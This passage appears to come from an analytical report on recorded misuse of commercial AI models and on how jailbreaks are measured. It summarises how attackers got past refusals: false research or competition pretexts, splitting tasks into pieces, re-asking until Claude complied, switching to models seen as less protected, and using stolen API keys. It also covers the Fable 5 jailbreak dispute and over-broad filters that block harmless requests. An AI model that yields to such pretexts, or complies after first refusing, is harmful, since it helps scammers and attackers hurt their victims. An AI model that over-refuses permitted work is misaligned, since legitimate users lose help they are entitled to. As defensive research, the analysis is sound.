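|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Moving from one computer to others inside a network | 6.5% |

Most people in the recorded misuse cases wanted Claude's help preparing an attack, and far fewer used it to move through a network they had already broken into. Four in five misused the coding agent Claude Code.

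Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of points for the person's threat profile, Claude's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They added the parts instead of multiplying them so that a zero in one part wouldn't make the whole score zero, as when somebody writes working malware but has no known victim. The score measures how worrying a case is, not how likely the attack is to succeed.

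The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the increase, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. If Anthropic got better at finding serious attackers, their share would grow even if the attackers hadn't changed. But people also used Claude more for work inside networks they had already entered and less for phishing, so some of the change may be real.

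Skill made little difference to how many techniques people used. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, the least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. The correlation between technical skill and the rest of the risk score was only 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. These figures cover only people whom Anthropic caught, and the most skilled may have been the best at avoiding detection. Still, a developer can't assume that unskilled users will ask only for simple things.

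People who used Claude to move through a network had risk scores about ten points higher than everyone else, partly because the scoring gives that activity a high weight. A state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 is a better clue to what makes an attacker dangerous. It got the maximum score of 100 with only 30 techniques, no more than many medium-risk accounts used. It stood out because the attackers had built software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help.

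### From romance scams to rocket guidance

Guru and colleagues classified what people did with Claude, but not how they got past its refusals. Individual cases give more detail about those methods. Anthropic published a large set of cases in September 2026, covering activity it had disrupted since December 2025. It chose the most notable and novel ones and says they aren't typical.

The attackers had little in common. A Chinese app studio used Claude to chat with at least 25,000 people in two weeks through more than 4,700 fake dating profiles. A French-speaking hacktivist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 organizations connected to European politics and broke into at least 14. A Chinese-speaking espionage group targeted about 50 organizations, and two of its operators were undergraduates.

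Other people used Claude for engineering work. A consultant in Mali designed a system for the state intelligence service to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. In northern Yemen, a group developed guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

OpenAI's cases include a lot of fraud and propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a fake dating agency, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. Its staff used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate messages and analyze the accounts. When asking for tax advice, some users gave their occupation as "scammer." In August, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported another Cambodian network that ran romance fraud, fake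 investments and bogus police scams.

The propaganda is also ordinary work done for a dishonest purpose. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes probably Chinese accounts that generated comments blaming AI data centers for higher electricity bills. Two months later, OpenAI banned Russian users who had promoted a dubious think tank (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research center in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

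Much of this misuse needs no jailbreak. A romance scammer's request to translate a love letter looks the same as a sincere person's, so even a perfect jailbreak defense would let it through. A company has to catch the scammer by looking at the account, the payments or what happens on other platforms.

### What attackers do after a refusal

When attackers were refused, many gave a false but ordinary reason for the request. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes an attacker linked to China who asked Gemini for help with a compromised system. After Gemini refused, the attacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, got useful help, and kept using that excuse for other requests. An Iranian state group claimed to be students or writers of security articles.

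The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a Chinese group that posed as a security researcher. The May edition describes attackers who told Gemini to act as a security expert and invented a research project to match. Such pretexts are hard to filter because students and security researchers ask the same questions for legitimate reasons.

Attempts to get around a model's safeguards don't always work. Another Chinese group used Gemini several days a week, but Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) says Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create capabilities that broke Google's rules. By May 2026, GTIG had seen no breakthrough in getting around the core security of leading models, and attackers were instead targeting the software connected to those models.

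Anthropic's cases show a similar mix of successes and failures. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic says its safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work into smaller pieces. The group in Yemen also split its work and hid the software's purpose. The safeguards blocked many, but not all, of its requests.

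Sometimes the attacker only had to ask again. Claude refused to write a report for a Chinese police surveillance program, then complied after further prompting, naming ten private citizens for the authorities to "control." In a related case, it complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. The dating studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled.

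These attackers adapt, at least in the sense that they try something else after a refusal. An experiment in which the attacker sends one fixed prompt and stops therefore tests the defense against someone less persistent than the people in these cases. But neither Anthropic nor Google describes anyone computing gradients to find a jailbreak, which fits Apruzzese and colleagues' argument that real attackers mostly use simple tactics.

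One attacker searched for working techniques on the scale of a laboratory experiment. The attacker, an AI company, wanted to train its own model on Claude's private reasoning, the text Claude writes while working out an answer. Anthropic says the company sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique. Nearly all failed, but the company used the ones that worked in a much larger campaign.

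That is far more than the 160 tries or 800 queries that Nasr and colleagues allowed in their automated attacks, so at least one attacker outside a laboratory has gone to this much trouble. But the company wanted to copy a commercial product and had the staff and money to do it. Its persistence doesn't show that somebody seeking help with a weapon would do the same.

Attackers also respond to refusals by switching to other models. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, gave up because of that model's safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose those models specifically because they considered them less protected. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already reported that attackers increasingly seemed to use several models.

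A refusal may not stop the project. ChatGPT refused to help a user connected to Chinese law enforcement plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports, which suggested to OpenAI that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider operation used at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models running on its own computers.

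### Stolen keys and replacement accounts

Many attackers get access through somebody else's account. Programs connect to a commercial model with an API key, a kind of password that also identifies the account to bill. The French-speaking hacktivist collected keys that other people had accidentally exposed online and used them for the whole month-long campaign. Criminals suspected of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

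A stolen key gives the attacker free computing power, can be resold, and makes the attack look like the work of the key's owner. The hacktivist also switched between keys, which mixed the malicious requests with the owners' normal traffic. A monitor that looks for suspicious accounts then has to pick the attack out of that traffic.

People without the skill to steal keys can buy access. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as its own private AI for writing malware, ran on commercial models, including Gemini. In May, the group also found tools that create accounts automatically, get past CAPTCHAs and phone verification, and combine many accounts into one connection.

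Bans slow some of these people down only briefly. One banned operator returned within days. A propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of copying Claude, had a pool of nearly 5,000 false accounts and quickly moved its traffic to another pool when Anthropic banned those accounts.

In the worked example of a safety case, an attacker took five days to get a new account. Somebody with a list of working keys would need far less time. If a ban caused no delay, the overall delay in that example would fall from 2 days per request to 1.5, and after 180 days the attacker would have made 72 days' progress instead of 60. A company therefore shouldn't assume that bans cause long delays unless it has tested attackers who use stolen keys.

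A ban can also come too late to disable what an attacker has built. When Anthropic banned the consultant in Mali, the surveillance system was already running on local computers with a local model, so the ban only ended Claude's work on the design. The group in Yemen had likewise built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

Attackers cannot always buy or steal the access they want. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days along the way. According to Anthropic, every attempt to reach the model failed, although the criminal stole keys to models that were already available.

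### Five kinds of attacker

The cases fall roughly into five profiles:

| Profile | Skill | Access | Persistence | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scammers and propagandists | Good at deceiving people, often not technical | Ordinary accounts, sometimes dozens | Daily work, with new accounts when needed | Usually limited for each victim, but there can be thousands of victims |
| Criminal hackers and hacktivists | Anything from beginner to expert | Their own accounts, stolen keys, resellers | Weeks or months | Extortion and theft of millions of people's data |
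| State-linked spies, police and weapons developers | Often expert in their own field | Accounts hidden behind foreign connections | Months, often with a team | Persecution, espionage and better weapons |
| Companies copying a model | Expert in AI | Thousands of false accounts | Months and millions of exchanges | Mostly commercial, but the copy may lack the original's safeguards |
| Scientists doing biology with possible weapons uses | Expert in biology | Resellers and hidden connections | From an hour to several weeks | Possibly catastrophic, but with no known intent to harm |

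The categories overlap, since a propagandist may work for a government and criminals may sell to one. Attackers listed as skilled in the table also may not be skilled at jailbreaking. A missile engineer may know no more about jailbreaks than the hobbyist, but has much more use for the model's answers.

None of the published cases matches the main attacker in Anthropic's 2025 safety documents, a person with a basic science degree who wants to build a weapon of mass destruction. The cases don't include hobbyists either, probably because threat intelligence teams have little reason to report minor misuse, such as getting a chatbot to swear.

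### The thin record on biological and chemical weapons

The September 2026 report contains five cases related to biological weapons. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of this kind about its own platform. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. It investigated them because their research could help make a weapon as well as a medicine, and because they had hidden where they were or what they were doing.

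The safeguards worked differently across the five cases. In the first, a filter blocked every request for help with a grant application about making a virus more dangerous. In the second, a researcher studying bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but filters on the stronger models limited the researcher to some of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judges that the help was mostly clerical.

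The third user got Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, an entire grant application on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two users worked on venoms and toxins with little interference, since Anthropic had designed the filters to stop novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new molecules.

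So we can learn little about jailbreaks from these cases. When the filter blocked a question, the first user's platform sent it to a model from a more permissive company. The last three needed no jailbreak. Anthropic concludes that filters can't distinguish good purposes from bad ones in such technical work, and that companies should offer the most advanced biological help only to users they have checked.

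Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. There is even less recorded evidence about chemical weapons, which aren't among the report's seven areas of misuse, although toxins can also serve as chemical weapons.

### Common harm and rare catastrophes

These records describe many cases of fraud and no mass-casualty attacks, but that difference in frequency does not show that defenses against fraud matter more.

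Suppose AI-assisted scams cost 100,000 people $1,000 each every year, for a total of $100 million. Suppose also that a biological attack doing $100 billion of damage has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year. The expected damage from the attack is $200 million a year, twice as much as from the scams. If the chance is 1 in 5,000 instead, the expected damage is $20 million a year, a fifth as much as from the scams.

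We can't tell from two years of records which of these chances is right, because two years would pass without an attack 99.6% of the time with the higher one and 99.96% of the time with the lower one. Misuse reports are useful for estimating the harm from scams, because scams happen constantly. For biological attacks, developers have to rely mainly on expert judgment and on tests of what the models can do.

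Even for scams, the damage is hard to measure. OpenAI estimated that the Cambodian dating scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. It based this mainly on what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, and it couldn't verify their figures, which they may have had reasons to exaggerate to their supervisors.

The two kinds of misuse also need different defenses. A company can ban a scammer after noticing a pattern, but if a few correct answers could help somebody cause a catastrophe, blocking those answers matters more than banning the user afterward.

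### What the records miss

A company can report only the attackers it detects, and it chooses which of those to write about. Detection and selection can bias the reports in opposite directions.

A hypothetical service has 1,000 careless attackers and 100 careful ones, so about 9% of its attackers are careful. The company catches and bans 60% of the careless attackers but only 5% of the careful ones. That is 600 careless attackers and 5 careful ones, so careful attackers make up less than 1% of the banned accounts. The company then publishes its ten most interesting cases, including all five careful attackers, who now make up half of the published cases, also far from their actual 9% share.

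The 832-account study is more exposed to the first distortion than the second, and the September report is exposed to both. Some of the attackers were careless. One Iranian group left its server's address and encryption key in a script it showed Gemini, which helped Google Threat Intelligence Group disrupt the attackers' operation.

Some customers also have agreements under which the AI company doesn't keep their conversations, so it can't search them later for misuse. The platform in the first biology case used a service with such an agreement to hide its users' requests, and continued to reach Claude that way after the bans.

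The gap is larger for open-weight models, because their developers can't see what people do with downloaded copies. Evidence from other sources occasionally reveals misuse. For example, Russian state hackers used malware in Ukraine that prompted an open-weight Qwen model to write commands for finding and copying documents. Google Threat Intelligence Group learned this by examining the malware, not from Gemini's logs.

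The same kind of evidence can reveal misuse of another company's model. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had prepared an attack using a flaw that the software's maker didn't know about. Based on the style of the code, the group had high confidence that the criminals had used an AI model, though it didn't think the model was Gemini. Neither example shows how much similar activity goes unnoticed.

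The companies also have an interest in showing that their safeguards work, and they can publish only the cases they caught. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it accuses of copying Claude. Those interests don't make the cases false, and outside investigators supplied or confirmed details of several of them. But the descriptions of particular operations are more trustworthy than general claims about how well the safeguards perform.

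### Whether attackers are saving their best jailbreaks

The records could also understate the threat if attackers have strong jailbreaks that they aren't using yet. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that this may be happening. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the company to find and patch, and the same jailbreak would be more valuable on a more capable model, so an attacker may prefer to wait.

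The post turns this into a small mathematical model. Let *h* be the jailbreak's half-life, the number of months in which it has a 50% chance of failing. Let *τ* be the number of months in which AI capabilities double. The post assumes that each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/*τ*).

The first part is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is what it would be worth. The product is highest at Δ = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*, or at zero if that number is negative. The post uses a doubling time of about 4.3 months, based on the length of tasks that AI can complete. This gives the following results, where using the jailbreak today is worth 1:

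| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best time to wait | Chance it still works | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 60 months | 82 months | 39% | 7.8 |

Waiting helps the attacker only if the half-life is longer than about three months. The last row uses five years, which the post cites as an estimate of how long secret software flaws typically survive. With that half-life, the attacker would wait nearly seven years, through 19 doublings, for a model that will presumably have very different safeguards, so the formula is hard to take seriously that far ahead.

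The comparison also omits the obvious option of using the jailbreak quietly now and again later. With a half-life of 12 months, waiting has an expected value of 1.9, while using the jailbreak today yields 1 immediately plus whatever it is still worth later. Waiting is better only if using it today has more than a 53% chance of ruining it, or more than 82% with a half-life of six months.

Using a jailbreak once probably doesn't carry much risk of detection on most topics. The hacktivist and the ShinyHunters affiliates used Claude for weeks, and one attacker reused the same excuse on Gemini after it had worked once. The risk may be high enough to justify waiting in biology, where companies monitor most closely. Scammers and extortionists need money now, so waiting suits them less than it suits a government, which could keep a jailbreak in reserve, as governments do with software flaws.

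The post also argues that many capable people may not be attacking models yet because the models aren't useful enough to them. This argument doesn't depend on anyone keeping a jailbreak secret, and it seems more likely to matter. The criminal who tried so hard to reach an unreleased Claude model shows that some attackers will put in more effort for a better model, and a developer can't learn how skilled the next attackers will be by studying the people it has already banned.

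If attackers are saving jailbreaks, strong new attacks should appear soon after the release of a much more capable model. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or its more restricted Mythos models up to August 2026. This finding and Zhipu's decision to give up on Fable are some evidence against a large hidden stock of jailbreaks. But Fable was publicly available for only the last part of that period, and an attacker with a good enough jailbreak might not have shown up in Anthropic's records.

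## How much a jailbreak helps an attacker, and the dispute over Claude Fable 5

The people in the misuse records wanted answers they could use. Many jailbreak tests only measure whether the model complied, but a model can comply and still give a useless answer.

### Answers that only look harmful

In 2023, researchers reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's refusals 43% of the time. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried the same attack and got mostly vague or incoherent answers. They therefore built StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests with a judge that rates how useful an answer seems as well as whether the model refused. The score is

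(1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2)/8,

where *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and *s* and *c* are ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the answer is. An answer with ratings of 4 and 2 scores 0.5. A willing answer with the lowest rating on both scores zero, the same as a refusal.

Five people rated 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that only searched for refusal phrases scored the answers 0.48 higher than the people did on average, while StrongREJECT scored them 0.01 higher.

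Part of the gap arose because jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming other models' refusals tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. But an attacker who could pick the best of the 37 for each request would have scored at least 0.95 on each of the study's three ordinary models.

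An attack's measured success still depends heavily on the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time when judged by a search for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when judged by a model following StrongREJECT's instructions. The attack ranked first of the eight under the phrase search and last under the model judge. On one of the models tested, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

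StrongREJECT's judge agrees with people fairly well. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labeled answers, and StrongREJECT's came second on both, with 89.5% and 93.0% agreement. JailbreakBench's judge did worse, and on the set that left out plain refusals, more than a third of the successes it reported were failures according to the human labels.

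A grader that agrees with people can still be wrong if the people can't tell whether the instructions would work. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) collected 154 answers from models that had deliberately answered falsely instead of refusing. StrongREJECT counted 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks. It also rarely changed its verdict when the researchers reordered the steps of ordinary how-to instructions so that they couldn't work.

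The paper's own method, SEAV, splits an answer into steps, searches the web for evidence about each one and checks their order. It counted 42.2% of the false answers as successes, although nobody had confirmed that all of them were wrong. On three of four public benchmarks, it rejected 22.1% to 51.0% of the sampled answers that had previously counted as successful jailbreaks.

SEAV accepts a step only if it finds support for it on the web, so it works best on information that an attacker could have looked up. It would probably reject a correct step that nobody has published, which is the kind of help developers should worry about most.

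### The jailbreak tax

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided having to judge harmful answers by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, jailbroke the models with eight attacks, and checked whether the answers were right. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded arithmetic problems to be about things like bombs, so that the model's real safety training would make it refuse.

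The jailbreak tax is (*B* − *J*)/*B*, where *B* is the share of questions that the original model gets right and *J* is the share of the jailbroken model's answers that are right. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. The prompt-rewriting attack PAIR had a tax of about 91% on these problems, so only about 8% of the answers it obtained were correct.

Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, reduced accuracy very little, but it got answers to fewer than one in five of the biology questions. Across the attacks, there was no clear relationship between success rate and loss of accuracy, so a tester has to measure both.

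The jailbreak tax wasn't lower for larger Llama models in these tests, but it was lower for more capable Claude models in a newer study. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and other science questions. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible. The two studies may not conflict, since 19 of the 28 jailbreaks disguised the request with a cipher, and weaker models often failed because they couldn't decode it.

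The strongest attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. The UK AI Security Institute developed it in February 2026. It uses a program with only black-box access to search for text that makes a filter miss the request that follows. On 25 harmful biology requests, the attack got past Anthropic's deployed filter 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, conclude that a safety case shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. This conclusion is inconvenient for Anthropic, which makes it more credible. But they used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones, and jailbreaks may reduce performance more on long tasks. In a preliminary test, some of the jailbreaks reduced an agent's performance by an average of 40%.

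A jailbreak with a low tax may still give an attacker little. Suppose a model completes 80% of a set of hacking tasks, and a jailbreak with a 10% tax reduces this to 72%. If the best freely available model completes 30% of the tasks, the jailbreak gives the attacker an uplift of 42 percentage points. If a new free model then completes 70%, the uplift falls to 2 points, even though the jailbreak hasn't changed. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 was largely about how the jailbroken model compared with freely available ones.

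### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9, 2026. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with filters that sent sensitive requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Before launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other testers spent thousands of hours attacking the models without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Quartz (2026).

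Within days, Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, posted screenshots and announced that he had broken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company distinguished between talking the model out of a refusal, which it called a familiar weakness of nearly all language models, and getting past its separate filters.

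On June 12, the government imposed export controls after learning of a different report. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Tom's Hardware notes that this included Anthropic's own staff who weren't US citizens. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

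In public, the government cited national security concerns about a potential jailbreak, and Anthropic called the suspension a misunderstanding, according to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*. On June 26, the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the negotiations had made significant progress. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter.

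Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, which is a static result for one known technique. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, consider both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they considered the old safeguards that strong, the technical case for the controls is hard to see, but this account of their view comes from Anthropic.

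### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic argues that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of an exploit.

This is a good argument about the answers in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique, because the researchers may have tried it only on easy vulnerabilities. Anthropic's post gives no details of how it ran the comparison, and a model can find a flaw much more easily if somebody points it to the right part of the program.

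Anthropic claims that Amazon's technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and it could test this more directly. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, so Anthropic could collect tasks that Mythos 5 can do and other available models can't, then use the technique to try to get Fable 5 to do them. A success rate near zero would support the claim, but Anthropic doesn't report such a test.

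Many outside observers thought the government had overreacted. Cybersecurity experts were urging it to lift the ban by June 15, according to the magazine that published Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The think tank CNAS (2026) pointed out that testers had found less general jailbreaks even when Anthropic's filters withstood 1,700 hours of attacks without a universal one. If one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to withdraw a model, probably no leading model could stay on the market.

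The government's caution makes more sense if officials couldn't tell, three days after launch, whether a bypass that worked on a few vulnerabilities would stop there or lead to a universal jailbreak. The UK institute had already made progress toward one in brief testing. But a worldwide shutdown was a disruptive way to find out, and the parties had no agreed standard for deciding when a jailbreak was serious enough to justify one. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* noted that it was still unclear how anyone would assess the next jailbreak.

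### A severity scale for jailbreaks

After the redeployment, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Software security already has a standard severity score for vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need one too because, as with vulnerabilities, nobody expects to eliminate them, so companies have to decide which to deal with first.

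The draft has four axes, which correspond fairly well to parts of a threat model:

| Axis | What raises the score | Related part of a threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do much more than with existing tools, even if already an expert | What the attacker could do anyway |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets, tasks or types of attack | Goal |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes little effort or skill with language models | Time and skill |
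| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Knowledge |

The scores add up to one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. IT Brief New Zealand reports that a public prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many hacking tasks would be CJS-4, while a jailbreak that produces an example from a common tutorial would be CJS-0.

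The company can raise the initial level but can't lower it. It can raise the level if, for example, the jailbreak exploits something that will take a long time to fix, or has already revealed a dangerous flaw in widely used software. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops immediately and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how public or easy to use it is.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that a vast number of servers relied on. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. A jailbroken model that finds it today gains the attacker nothing, because every scanner detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the attacker's alternatives have changed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026)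 makes a similar point about risk thresholds, because an ability that is advanced today may be routine later.

The moving baseline is the scale's best feature because it lets the scale measure uplift, which an attack success rate does not measure. It also makes scores go out of date. The capability gain usually falls as other tools improve, but the discoverability score can rise suddenly if somebody posts a secret technique online.

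Adding the scores is reasonable if each extra point on any axis multiplies the danger by about the same amount. But jailbreaks with the same total can suit very different attackers. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4. A secret technique that gives experts major new abilities on many tasks, but takes months of skilled work to use, might score 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 8. A public trick that gives a little help with a few tasks might score 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8. The secret technique would be more useful to a government's hackers, and the public trick to a teenager. A company should therefore publish the four scores along with the level.

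The scale also leaves out much of a threat model, including how many people want to attack, whether they fear losing their accounts, and how quickly the company would notice them. Anthropic excludes fraud and scams from the filters that the scale accompanies, although scammers are prominent in the misuse records. The scale would need changes for biology because its highest score for capability gain requires expert-level output or a large benefit to experts. Anthropic's 2025 safety argument about biological weapons, however, was about people with only basic training.

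The scale rates a jailbreak that somebody has already found. It can help a company decide how quickly to respond, but not how long a red team should search or what resources the team should assume an attacker has.

### When the developer does the grading

According to Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the capability gain was zero or close to it. If the gain was zero, the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 on the draft scale without anyone considering the other three axes. The rule against lowering a score would not prevent this, because the capability gain is judged before a score is assigned.

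The company making that judgment would have a strong interest in a low score, which protects its sales and its relationship with the government. Anthropic had just lost access to its flagship product for more than two weeks. The other companies working on the draft have expertise, but several also sell AI models and could benefit from lenient rules. Researchers who report jailbreaks have the opposite incentive, since a severe finding brings them more attention and perhaps more money.

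Counting other companies' jailbroken models as existing tools could create another problem. Suppose attackers can jailbreak three companies' models to produce the same dangerous exploit. Each company could then report a capability gain of zero, and none would have to fix its model. The scale should compare a jailbreak with what attackers can get without breaking another company's safeguards, or at least report both comparisons.

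Anthropic's assessment of the Amazon report may still be right. Anthropic named the models that it says could reproduce the results, so someone without a stake in the answer could repeat the test with the same vulnerabilities, hints and number of tries. Anthropic has also promised to notify the government about significant jailbreaks and let the government test new safeguards independently. It would be better still if a government institute or another outside group set the capability score, at least when the developer wants to set it at zero.

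### The price of caution

Anthropic's case that the jailbreak was minor also depends on how it designed Fable 5's filters. It built them to block clearly malicious work, such as writing ransomware, and risky professional work, such as developing exploits. It also built them to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A weak jailbreak may get the model to answer requests in this margin but not the dangerous ones, and Anthropic says this is true of all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June.

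To see what such a margin costs, suppose a company receives a million security-related requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The error rates here are invented:

| | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin | 5%, or 50 a day | 2%, or 19,980 a day |
| Wide margin | 1%, or 10 a day | 10%, or 99,900 a day |

The wide margin stops 40 more harmful requests but blocks 79,920 more harmless ones, about 2,000 for each additional harmful one. If tries are independent, an attacker who keeps rewording a request needs 69 tries instead of 14 for an even chance of success, which slows the attacker down and gives the company's monitors more attempts to notice. The trade may be good if the 40 requests would have produced exploits that no other tool could write, but it is bad if any cheap model would have given the same answers.

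The filter that Anthropic added after the Amazon report seems closer to the bad trade. Anthropic admits that the filter blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker may lose very little unless Opus 4.8 refuses. The filter may have been worth adding to end the suspension, but by Anthropic's reasoning it did little for security.

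Anthropic had a better reason for caution in biology, where its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give significant uplift to somebody developing a biological weapon. It launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range of blocked questions as sometimes comically broad, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, quotes a user who joked that the model still wouldn't explain how babies are made. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

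In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the system now sends about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. People can ask about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, but Fable 5 still doesn't handle virology, toxicology or the design of molecules. Professional biologists can't yet use it for much of their research, so Anthropic plans to give vetted biologists access.

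Excessive blocking can also lead customers to use other models. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that by September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session.

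Anthropic says it checked that the new biology filter still generally catches harmful requests, but it doesn't say how many the filter misses. An 85% reduction could come from a more accurate filter that lets through nothing dangerous, or from simply making the old filter less strict. Outsiders can't tell which happened without miss rates from before and after the change, measured against attackers who know the filter's new rules.
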